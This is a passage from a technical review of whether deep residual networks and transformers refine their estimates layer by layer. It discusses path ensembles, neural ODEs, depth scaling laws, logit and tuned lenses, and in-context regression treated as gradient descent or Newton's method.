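| 8 layers, 23 functions per block | 3 | 2⁶⁹ | 13,824 | 7.37% |
| 14 layers, 10 functions per block | 6 | 2⁶⁰ | 1.8 million | 6.42% |
| 110 layers, 1 function per block | 54 | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁵⁴ | 6.61% |

The 14-layer network does about as well as the 110-layer one, although none of its paths goes through more than six blocks. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 does not require a long sequence of blocks, but poor evidence that the number of paths matters. The network with the most paths by the first count has the highest error, and by the second count a network with 1.8 million paths matches one with 18 quadrillion.

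The count also depends on notation. The sum of several functions of x is a function of x, so a multi-residual block is an ordinary residual block with a wider learned function. Conversely, splitting each learned function of an ordinary ResNet into a sum of two halves would square the first count without changing the network. The experiment therefore mainly shows that width can replace depth, within limits. In a second comparison, a 30-layer network with four functions per block had an error of 5.89 percent, compared with 6.02 percent for a 110-layer ResNet of the same size. But an 8-layer network with four functions per block had an error of 9.28 percent, compared with 7.75 percent for a 24-layer ResNet. Abdi and Nahavandi estimate that extra functions become more useful than extra depth only beyond about 20 layers.

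Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without relying on an exponential number of paths. They reasoned that if gradients fade after about 17 blocks, a deeper network cannot train all its blocks together. So they built a wider network with 17 blocks, which outperformed the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

### How a block copes with a changed input

Greff and colleagues ask how a block in one of these subnetworks can still work when its input changes. After a deletion, the next block receives a hidden state that lacks the deleted block's contribution, which was present throughout training. A similar change makes VGG fail. Counting the surviving paths does not explain why ResNet blocks keep working.

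Greff and colleagues argue that removing a block does limited harm because blocks refine an estimate of the same features, so the next block still receives a usable estimate. Reordering blocks does limited harm for the same reason. Stochastic depth helps because it discourages blocks from relying on particular earlier corrections. They add that a network could still learn to depend on a certain order, so they expect moderate damage rather than none.

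A simpler explanation is that most updates are small. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) measured the updates in a 110-layer ResNet and found that those after the first block of each stage were tiny compared with the hidden state. Removing one of these updates hardly changes the next block's input, so that block could keep working even if it were unrelated to its neighbors. Chang and colleagues consider their results consistent with refinement, but updates can be small without refining an estimate.

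Updates are small even before training. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated that with random weights, batch normalization gives every update a variance of about 1, while the variance of the running sum grows by about 1 with every block. The update from block ℓ therefore supplies only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of the block's output, or about 2 percent at block 50. De and Smith then replaced the normalization with a learned number that multiplies each update. Networks with 1,000 layers trained well when this number started at zero, but even 100-layer networks failed to train when it started at 1. Training can enlarge the updates later, but they start small whether or not the blocks go on to refine anything.

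### Observations that separate the two views

| Observation in image networks | Ensemble of paths | Refinement within a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one block does little harm | Expected, since half the paths remain | Expected, since the next block receives a similar estimate |
| Error rises smoothly with more deletions | Expected if short paths matter most | Expected, since the estimate gets gradually worse |
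| Dimension-changing blocks matter more | Not expected from counting paths | Expected, since they start a new level of features |
| Blocks still work in a different order | Not explained, since the new paths had no training | Expected, within limits |
| Most of the gradient follows short paths | Central claim | Compatible, but not predicted |
| A wide 14-layer network matches a 110-layer one | Expected | Compatible, but not predicted |

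The third observation is hard to explain on the ensemble view, because every block lies on exactly half of the paths, so path counting predicts equal damage from each deletion. However, it does not establish refinement, because the first block of a stage also makes a much larger update, which would be enough to explain the difference in damage.

Reordering could provide a sharper test. Swapping two blocks that are far apart leaves only about a quarter of the paths in their original order, the same share that would remain after deleting both blocks. If only the intact paths contribute, swapping the blocks should do at least as much harm as deleting them. If the blocks can refine the same features from either position, swapping should do less harm. The published results do not allow this comparison, because Veit and colleagues plotted the damage from reordering against a measure of overall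 disorder rather than the number of blocks moved. Small updates could also explain a mild effect, so the test would have to rule them out, for instance by comparing swaps of blocks whose updates are equally large.

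## Smooth steps or averaged guesses: the evidence from loss and depth

Small updates are consistent with two accounts of refinement. In one, each layer takes a short step along a smooth path, and the next layer continues from there. In the other, each layer produces its own rough estimate of the whole change, and adding up the estimates averages out their errors.

Suppose four layers have to move a number from 0 to 1. If they take smooth steps, each layer moves the number about 0.25 from where the previous layer left it. If they average, each layer makes its own estimate of the whole distance, say 1.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.9, and adds a quarter of it. The result is 1.05, and the order of the estimates doesn't matter. Extra layers reduce the error at different rates in the two cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by measuring how the loss changes with depth.

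### Layers as steps along a smooth path

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which a quantity changes. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the stack of layers with such an equation. A network supplies the rate of change of the hidden state h at every depth s between 0 and 1, and a numerical solver computes the output. The simplest solver, Euler's method, takes n equal steps:

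$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{n}\,f\!\left(h_l, \tfrac{l}{n}\right)$$

Each of the n steps in Euler's method is a residual block with the update f/n. The thesis *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) describes neural ODEs as the continuous limit of residual networks. For example, if the rate of change equals h and h starts at 1, the exact value of h at time 1 is 2.718. Euler's method gives 2.441 with 4 steps, 2.566 with 8 and 2.638 with 16, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error.

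Any residual network fits this formula, because f can be n times the update. The smooth-dynamics view also requires neighboring blocks to compute nearly the same function. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) proved in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that the gap between a ResNet and its ODE is guaranteed to shrink with depth only if the blocks change smoothly from one to the next. They also trained a 300-layer network on the function −x²/2 and found that the paths of different inputs crossed, which solutions of an ODE cannot do.

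Training can preserve smoothness that is there at the start. Sander and colleagues proved this for linear blocks with a small initial loss, and Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extended it to nonlinear ones. Marion and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10, starting either with the same random weights in every layer or with independent ones, and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth. (GELU is a smooth version of ReLU.)

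| Activation function | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

ResNets are normally initialized with independent weights, so an ordinary ResNet probably doesn't follow an ODE in this sense. The networks that did were less accurate.

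A smooth path may still exist on average. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that networks with independent starting weights approach a "Neural Mean ODE" as they get deeper, provided that the updates have the right scale. Each layer acts as a noisy sample, and the average that it samples from changes smoothly with depth. After a fixed number of training steps, the network's distance from this ODE is at most proportional to

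$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nM}}$$

where M is the number of units in each block. The first term comes from taking finite steps and the second from sampling. In such a network, the layers follow a smooth path and average out noise at the same time.

### How fast the loss should fall

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) worked out what each account predicts for a network with n layers. At the best possible output, the slope of the loss is zero, so a small error in the final hidden state raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of that error.

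If n layers average their guesses, each contributes an error of about 1/n. The variances of independent errors add, so the total variance is about n × 1/n² = 1/n. The final error is about 1/√n, and the loss it causes is about 1/n.

A step along a smooth path has some error because the right direction changes during the step. In a step of length 1/n, the direction changes by about 1/n, so the error is about 1/n². If the errors from the n steps are independent, their variances add up to n × 1/n⁴ = 1/n³. If the errors all point the same way, as in the Euler example, they add up to 1/n, and the loss is about 1/n².

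These predictions for smooth paths assume that training has converged. If each layer's direction is still wrong by an amount that doesn't depend on n, the layer's error is about 1/n, as with averaging.

| Case | Error per layer | Loss due to limited depth | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | 1/n | 1/n | Halves it |
| Smooth path, independent errors | 1/n² | 1/n³ | Cuts it to an eighth |
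| Smooth path, errors in the same direction | 1/n² | 1/n² | Cuts it to a quarter |
| Smooth path, incomplete training | 1/n | 1/n | Halves it |

### Hidden states in Pythia

Liu and colleagues ran Pythia-410m, a 24-layer language model, on about two million tokens of web text and measured how far each layer turned the hidden state. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the middle layers by about 26 degrees each. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the angles were similar throughout the middle layers. The hidden states of the remaining 0.4 percent, usually the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, except that OPT's last layer did not turn the state by a large angle.

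They concluded that most layers do not compose features. They argued that if layers did, simple tokens should need fewer of them, and a deeper model should repeat a shallower model's early layers before adding new ones. (Csordás and colleagues have compared shallow and deep models directly, using linear maps.) But this argument rules out only a strict form of composition, in which each layer adds one level of abstraction. The first head of an induction circuit writes "preceded by A" whether or not the next token is easy to predict, so a layer can give every token an update of similar size and still write new features.

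Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between neighboring updates. On a smooth path, neighboring updates should point in nearly the same direction, but the angles were generally large. The researchers take this as evidence for averaging, although layers that write unrelated features would also produce nearly perpendicular updates. Averaging predicts some agreement between updates. If every update is a shared estimate plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.1 between updates means that the shared part makes up only a tenth of each update's squared length, and a cosine of zero means that the layers have no shared estimate to improve. Large angles are therefore better evidence against a smooth path than for averaging.

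### The depth term in the Chinchilla runs

To measure the effect of depth on the loss, Liu and colleagues used losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They assumed that width m, depth n and the number of training tokens D each contribute a separate term:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_n}{n^{\alpha_n}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0$$

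L₀ is the loss that no model could remove. The fit excluded the 40 runs with the highest losses and matched the other 203 with an average error of 0.4 percent. It gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the layer count excluded the first and last layers. A converged smooth path would give 1/n³, and its exponent of 3 is six standard errors from 1.2. The exponent of 2 in the 1/n² version is a little under three standard errors away.

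The fit is less decisive than its small error suggests. Liu and colleagues chose the additive formula based on earlier theory and experiments and did not derive it. They expect terms that mix width and depth to be small in large models, but many of the Chinchilla models are small. Depth also rose with width $m$ in these models, roughly in proportion to $m^{0.67}$. If that relation were exact, a depth term with exponent 1.2 would look the same as a width term with exponent 0.8, which is close to the 0.98 they found for width. Only models that depart from the trend can separate the two terms.

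They also repeated the fit on 200 random resamplings of the data and got an average depth exponent of 1.01 (standard deviation 0.02). The resampling is not a reliable guide to the uncertainty, because that spread is far too small for an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 and the original estimate of 1.2 lies well outside it.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the analysis to other models, but their main fits set the depth exponent to 1 in advance. They call the width and depth results for Pythia "less strongly conclusive" because they had to estimate three numbers from six models. In the Farseer family, depth is exactly proportional to width, so the two effects cannot be separated. Depth also contributes least to the reducible loss in a model with the best shape and amount of data for its computing budget. Their formula puts the data, width and depth terms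 of such a model in the ratio 3:2:1, so doubling only the depth would remove about a twelfth of the reducible loss.

Varying depth at a fixed width avoids having to separate their effects. Fahim and Karim (2026) did this at a width of 512 in *The Depth Delusion*, and the loss did not fall steadily. It was 3.543 with 8 layers, 3.435 with 16, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. A 1/n law fitted to the first two values predicts 3.381 for 32 layers. Fahim and Karim attribute the lack of steady improvement to weak gradients in the early layers, but they used one learning rate and one random seed throughout, so the deeper models may just have needed different training settings.

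### Students of a known teacher

Liu and colleagues also trained small residual "student" networks, with 6 to 48 layers, to match the outputs of a 128-layer "teacher" network with random weights. The teacher's hidden state followed a smooth path when all its layers had the same weights, and a path resembling a random walk when each layer's weights were independent.

Students of the independent teacher had a depth exponent close to 1 in every setting. Their hidden states also resembled Pythia's. The updates were similar in size, shrank as 1/n, and were nearly perpendicular to neighboring updates. Students of the smooth teacher reached an exponent near 3 when training converged.

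A further experiment gave each student block two MLPs, arranged like a more accurate ODE solver. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) had proposed a similar test, on the grounds that a network that really works like a numerical solver should behave like one when it learns a known ODE. The new blocks raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it near 1 with the independent one, so the two mechanisms are distinct in small networks.

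It is harder to say which of them a language model resembles. As Liu and colleagues made the smooth teacher's target probabilities more sharply peaked, training became too slow to converge, which lowered the exponent from 3 to 1. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked too, and Liu and Gore place the later training of language models in that regime. An exponent near 1 could therefore come from a smooth path that the model has not finished learning. Liu and colleagues reply that their formula isolates the effect of depth after training has converged, but that again depends on the additive form. The angles between updates don't distinguish the two cases either, since neighboring updates were far from parallel even in students of the smooth teacher.

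### Other routes to the same exponent

Chizat's result allows a third possibility, that noisy layers around a smooth average path produce the same exponent. For blocks like a transformer's MLPs, the squared sampling error is at most proportional to m/(nM), where m is again the width of the hidden state. M is usually comparable to m, so this bound scales as about 1/n at any width, which matches the separate depth term in the Chinchilla fit.

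So could layers that correct each other's errors. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyzed models with linear attention, which uses raw attention scores instead of converting them into weights that sum to one. Each layer performs a step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, starting from the error that the previous layers left. The loss falls as a power of depth, and the data determine the exponent. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, rederive it as

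$$\frac{a+b-1}{a}$$

Here a describes how quickly the variance of the inputs declines from the strongest direction to the weakest, and b describes the same decline for the weights that generate the answers. The exponent is 1 when a = b = 1 and 1.5 when a = b = 2. Both values are compatible with 1.2 ± 0.3, even though these layers refine an estimate step by step instead of averaging independent guesses.

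Peng and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the Chinchilla fit, argue that linear attention is a poor guide to language models because it cannot single out relevant tokens. They trained models with ordinary attention to find the two items in a prompt most similar to a query and average their labels. In the main version, the context stays fixed across layers, so the output is exactly the average of n separate predictions. The loss is then

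$$C + \frac{A-C}{n}$$

where A is the average squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A is 4 and C is 1, one layer gives a loss of 4, two give 2.5 and four give 1.75, but no depth can bring it below 1. In the trained models, both C and A − C settled at constant values as depth increased, so the loss fell as 1/n toward a floor.

The experiment shows that training leaves enough differences between the layers for averaging to keep helping. It cannot show that a language model's layers average, because the design forces these layers to do so. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/n scaling when they let the layers update the context, but they have no clear theory for that case.

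### Averaging within groups of layers

Liu and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with a weaker form of composition. Layers may form groups that do different jobs, with similar layers averaging their errors within each group. If a model has g groups of n/g layers, each group's squared error is proportional to g/n. If g stays fixed, adding layers still reduces the loss as 1/n. The exponent is the same for one group as for ten, so we cannot use it to infer how many dependent steps a model performs. A model whose loss follows this law could contain both induction circuits and the two-step recall of Austin.

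To look for such groups, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time. The model recovered the answer when they restored a state at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers, or at "downtown" in a later group. In published results for three other models, the groups covered more layers in deeper models, as Liu and colleagues would expect if extra depth enlarges existing groups.

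A hidden state contains everything earlier layers wrote, so restoring it can recover the answer at many consecutive layers even if only one layer supplied the fact. Liu and colleagues therefore rely on a subtler sign, the fluctuation in the probability of "Seattle" from layer to layer within each group. They attribute this to several layers storing noisy versions of the same information. They tested one prompt with one sample of noise, and only the largest of six Pythia models answered it well enough to be used.

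## Does a transformer's prediction improve layer by layer?

How fast loss falls with depth does not show what the layers are estimating. In a language model, the obvious candidate is the next-token prediction, which has a target outside the network, the token that actually comes next. It is also easy to look for at any layer, because a transformer's hidden states all have the same width, so any of them can be multiplied by the model's output matrix to get a prediction.

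### Reading a prediction from a hidden state

The logit lens, a method from 2020, does exactly this. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) The model's real scores depend on the hidden state entering layer l and on all the updates still to come:

$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

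$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The result is what the model would output without layer l or any later layer. In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily, but Belrose and colleagues found that the method fails on several other models. On a sample text, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token instead of a plausible next token.

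The lens can fail even when the hidden state contains everything needed for the final prediction. Ignoring normalization, suppose a model has only two tokens, "the" and "cat", and the two entries of the hidden state are their scores. The later layers subtract 3 from the first entry in every context.

| Context | Middle hidden state | Logit lens probability of "the" | Final hidden state | Final probability of "the" |
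|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 1) | 98% | (2, 1) | 73% |
| Second | (4, 2) | 88% | (1, 2) | 27% |

The lens gives "the" far too much probability, but adding (−3, 0) before reading the state would recover the final prediction exactly. A different problem arises if the middle layers store the same information in other directions, for instance with the two entries swapped. The tuned lens corrects for both:

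$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The learned vector $b_l$ approximates the average of the updates from later layers, and the learned matrix $A_l$ maps the directions used at layer $l$ to those used at the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate pair for each layer. They trained the lens to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next token, so training did not reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacked.

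In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's hidden states. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens relies at least partly on information that the model uses.

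The tuned lens works much less well on images. *LatentLens* (2026) reports tests of it on four language models that take in images as a series of visual tokens. The tuned lens raised the interpretability score from 7.1 to 8.9 percent in one model and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. A hidden state at a visual token may mainly hold information for later positions to use, in which case a next-token prediction is the wrong thing to look for.

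### Predictions that drift in a foreseeable direction

Greff and colleagues required that the errors of an estimate average to zero. Belrose and colleagues apply a similar condition to predictions. Let $q_l(v)$ be the probability that the lens gives token v at layer l, and let p(v) be the model's final probability. The lens is unbiased if, for every token,

$$\mathbb{E}[q_l(v)] = \mathbb{E}[p(v)]$$

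where the average is over all positions in a dataset. In the two-token example, the logit lens gives "the" an average of 93 percent and the final layer gives it 50 percent. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, puts this bias at about 1 bit. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

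This matters because a sensible forecast should not change in a predictable direction. If a forecaster's noon estimate of the chance of rain is always 20 points higher than the evening estimate, the forecaster should lower it at noon. Similarly, predictions that drift in a foreseeable direction from layer to layer are biased estimates of the final prediction. GPT-Neo's hidden states therefore do not meet the condition in the coordinates of the output matrix.

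The tuned lens has much lower bias, but this is weak evidence that the model's layers meet the condition, because training the lens almost enforces it. If the lens gives "the" too much probability on average, changing $b_l$ can reduce the excess, which improves the match that training rewards. A lens could also meet the condition exactly while ignoring the text, by always outputting the model's average probabilities, just as a fur detector could count as an unbiased estimate of wheels.

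### The loss from layer to layer

Falling loss is better evidence of improvement than low bias, because loss measures each prediction against the token that comes next. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, as it completed 330 English idioms. The median loss on the correct last word fell almost steadily through the layers whether or not the model completed the idiom correctly, though it ended higher when the model was wrong.

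To look for signs of uncertainty, they also took minus the logarithm of the final probability that the model gave its own chosen word for each idiom. This averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 65 and 15 percent. A randomly chosen correct completion had a lower value than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 percent of the time. A high value is a useful warning of error, but the measure depends only on the last layer, so it would work equally well in a model that did not refine anything. The falling median does bear on refinement, but it comes from one model, and a median can fall steadily while individual predictions get worse at some layers.

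Accuracy can also peak in the middle layers and then decline when the examples in a prompt have misleading answers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes this earlier finding, which Belrose and colleagues extended to more models. The later layers may still be getting better at predicting what comes next in that prompt, since its examples set a pattern of wrong answers. Whether the estimate improves therefore depends on what one assumes the model is estimating.

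The tuned lens is also limited as a test of refinement because it can do part of the later layers' work. In the earlier two-block example, block 1 wrote an intermediate result, b, and block 2 added it to the answer, a. The logit lens would show no improvement after block 1, because b does not affect the output yet. But a tuned lens could learn a matrix that adds b to a, so its prediction would improve after block 1. Steady improvement under the tuned lens therefore shows that useful information accumulates, but the layers may be computing intermediate results rather than refining a prediction. This would fit a four-phase account that *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* summarizes, in which a model first assembles words from tokens, then builds features, then combines the features into candidate predictions, and finally suppresses irrelevant ones.

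Comparing hidden states directly avoids the need to train a lens. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) recorded the hidden states of six language models at the end of 1,024 passages. They compared each intermediate state with the final state from the same passage and with the final states from the other 1,023. A competitor is a final state from another passage that is closer to the intermediate state than the same-passage final state is.

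In all six models, a state was closer to its own final state than to the average alternative from the first measured layer onward. Many individual alternatives were still closer, but the number of these competitors generally fell with depth. When the researchers measured closeness by angle, new competitors kept appearing as others dropped out. They proved that a state moving in a straight line toward its final state can never gain a competitor, so the real paths must have curved.

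This rules out the simplest picture of convergence but does not establish refinement. A random walk also gets closer to its endpoint, and its path bends too. Distance to the final state can also fail to show progress. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the Euclidean distance stayed nearly constant through some middle layers while the state's direction moved closer to that of the final state. This can happen when the state also gets longer. If its length rises from 0.2 to 0.8 of the final length and its cosine with the final state rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance does not change.

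### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to record the top prediction at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about 33 percent of the final predictions. About 80 percent of the first-layer predictions of these common tokens had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all first-layer predictions of rare tokens. The other models followed a similar pattern.

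Gupta and colleagues describe how a transformer arrives at its prediction as "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers have little information about the context, so the best guess at that stage is a common token, which later layers replace with a more suitable one.

This is not necessarily the kind of bias that Belrose and colleagues warn about. Suppose "the" comes next in 5 percent of contexts and every other token is rarer. A forecaster who has not read the text should always give "the" a probability of 5 percent, which makes it the top prediction every time. After reading the text, the forecaster might give it 50 percent in a tenth of the contexts and zero in the rest. The average is still 5 percent, but "the" is now the top prediction only a tenth of the time.

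It is harder to decide whether replacing a guess counts as refining it, because the answer depends on what the estimate is. Replacement counts if the estimate is the whole probability distribution, since a forecast should improve by moving from word frequencies to a prediction based on the text, but not if the estimate is a particular candidate word, since "the" is not a rough version of "cat". Treating the distribution as the estimate is more reasonable, but it makes the theory easy to satisfy, because any model whose final predictions are better than word frequencies will have refined its estimate in this sense, however its layers do so.

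A stricter test is whether early predictions already contain information about the particular text. The 20 percent of common-token predictions that survive do not show that they do, because a fixed guess of "the" survives whenever the final prediction is "the". The same problem affects comparisons of when different kinds of words become the top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Some of this difference must come from guessing, because determiners are common.

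Multi-token answers are more informative. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", the preceding text makes "City" a very likely next token. The early layers therefore do use the context when it makes the next token easy to predict.

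### Whether the lens supplies the guess

The common-word guesses might come from the lens instead of the model. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. If an early hidden state contains little usable information, the lens minimizes its error by predicting average token frequencies, which it can store in $b_l$. It would then output "the" even if nothing in the hidden state favored "the".

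A lens can easily store these frequencies in $b_l$. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that a single direction approximately encodes the token frequencies of the training text in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix gives scores close to the logarithms of the frequencies, so $b_l$ only needs to point the same way. The models also use this direction in their final hidden states, and rely on it less as informative context accumulates. This makes it plausible that early layers use it too, but the study measured only final states.

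In the first of three checks, Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average final probability, and the two matched. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate common tokens on average, but a lens that had only memorized the averages would also pass.

They also point out that common tokens dominate only in early layers, even though every layer's lens has the same training objective. They argue that if the objective caused this, common tokens would dominate in every layer. However, a lens needs to rely on token frequencies only where the hidden state is uninformative, so an effect caused by the objective would also be concentrated in the early layers.

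In the third and strongest check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B while cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. The token was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. But the other common tokens kept their full weight, and because common tokens share a direction, a lens that learned to favor the others could have raised "the" too.

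The logit lens, which has no learned constant, gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early predictions. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early layers, but then no independent method confirms the early guesses. Under both explanations, a linear map can extract little about the next token from the first layers. To show that the model makes a guess and then revises it, researchers could remove the common-token direction from early hidden states and test whether later layers depend on it.

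### One gradient step per attention layer

Nobody knows what an ideal estimate should look like halfway through a model processing ordinary text, but this is known exactly for linear regression, which transformers can learn to do from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. The rule connecting inputs to outputs changes with every prompt, so the model cannot memorize it.

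von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on this problem. The loss for a rule that multiplies every input by w is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

and a gradient step with step size η changes w by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,(y_i - w x_i)$$

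Without storing w, the layer subtracts what the new rule explains from every example's output, so the next layer works on what remains. The construction uses linear attention, which works with the raw scores. Each token holds a pair (x, y), its query and key are both x, and its value is −y. The layer multiplies the result by η/N.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct rule is to double the input. The new input is 3, so the correct answer is 6, and its token starts as (3, 0). Let η be 0.2, so η/N is 0.1. At the new token, the query 3 gives scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6 with the two examples. The layer multiplies these scores by the values, −2 and −4, to get −6 and −24. Multiplying their sum, −30, by 0.1 gives −3. The second entry of the new token changes from 0 to −3, and flipping the sign at the end gives a prediction of 3. The same calculation reduces the outputs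 of the two examples to 1 and 2.

| After layer | First example | Second example | New token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

This is a clear case of iterative estimation, because the same entry represents the same quantity after every layer and the error halves each time. The model can also compute the gradient, which depends on the examples in the prompt and not on the unknown answer. But the layers correct only the examples' outputs. The new token only adds up the corrections, so resetting its second entry to 0 after the first layer would introduce an error that later layers would not correct.

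Training can find this solution. von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples and ten numbers per input. Its predictions almost perfectly matched one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the construction. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, the estimate diverged because the layer had learned a step size suited to a single step. When they scaled each step to three quarters of its size, the loss fell steadily for 50 repetitions. Repeating layers works less well in ordinary language models.

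The construction requires each token to hold both an input and its output. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to match only one gradient step. Its first layer apparently copied each output into the preceding token, and the second layer performed the step. An induction circuit divides its work similarly, so even here the model composes features before it can refine an estimate.

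### Faster than gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several layers improved faster than the construction predicts, doing better than the same number of gradient steps. The gradient steps matched the models when each step also transformed the inputs to correct for some directions varying more than others.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention. They compared it with Newton's method, a second-order method, which means that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example above, the exact solution is w = 10/5, where 10 is the sum of the products of inputs and outputs, and 5 is the sum of the squared inputs, S. Newton's method estimates 1/S with a number M, which it improves by repeating

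$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M$$

Starting from M = 0.1 gives the same first prediction as gradient descent, 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 3, but later predictions improve much faster.

| Step | Gradient descent | Error left | Newton's method | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1/4 | 4.5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 1/8 | 5.625 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 1/16 | 5.977 | 1/256 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 1/32 | 5.9999 | 1/65,536 |

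Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining fraction of the error, while each step of Newton's method squares it. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts of up to 40 examples, each with an input of 20 numbers, then froze it and trained a separate readout for every layer. The predictions improved through the layers. Each layer from about the third to the ninth made as much progress as roughly three Newton steps, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps.

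The difference was clearest when half the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still did as well as 21 Newton steps.

As with the tuned lens, the separate readouts could compute part of the prediction themselves. But they do not automatically produce improvement. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same task, and its predictions did not improve across layers. The experiment doesn't show that the transformer stores its estimate in the same format at every layer.

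The evidence also does not identify the exact algorithm. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run k Newton steps in k + 8 layers, but each middle layer of their trained model made about as much progress as three Newton steps, so the model must have been doing something else. They claim only that it approximates some second-order method. They also note later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method, which makes their result easier to reconcile with that of von Oswald and colleagues.

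### From regression to ordinary language models

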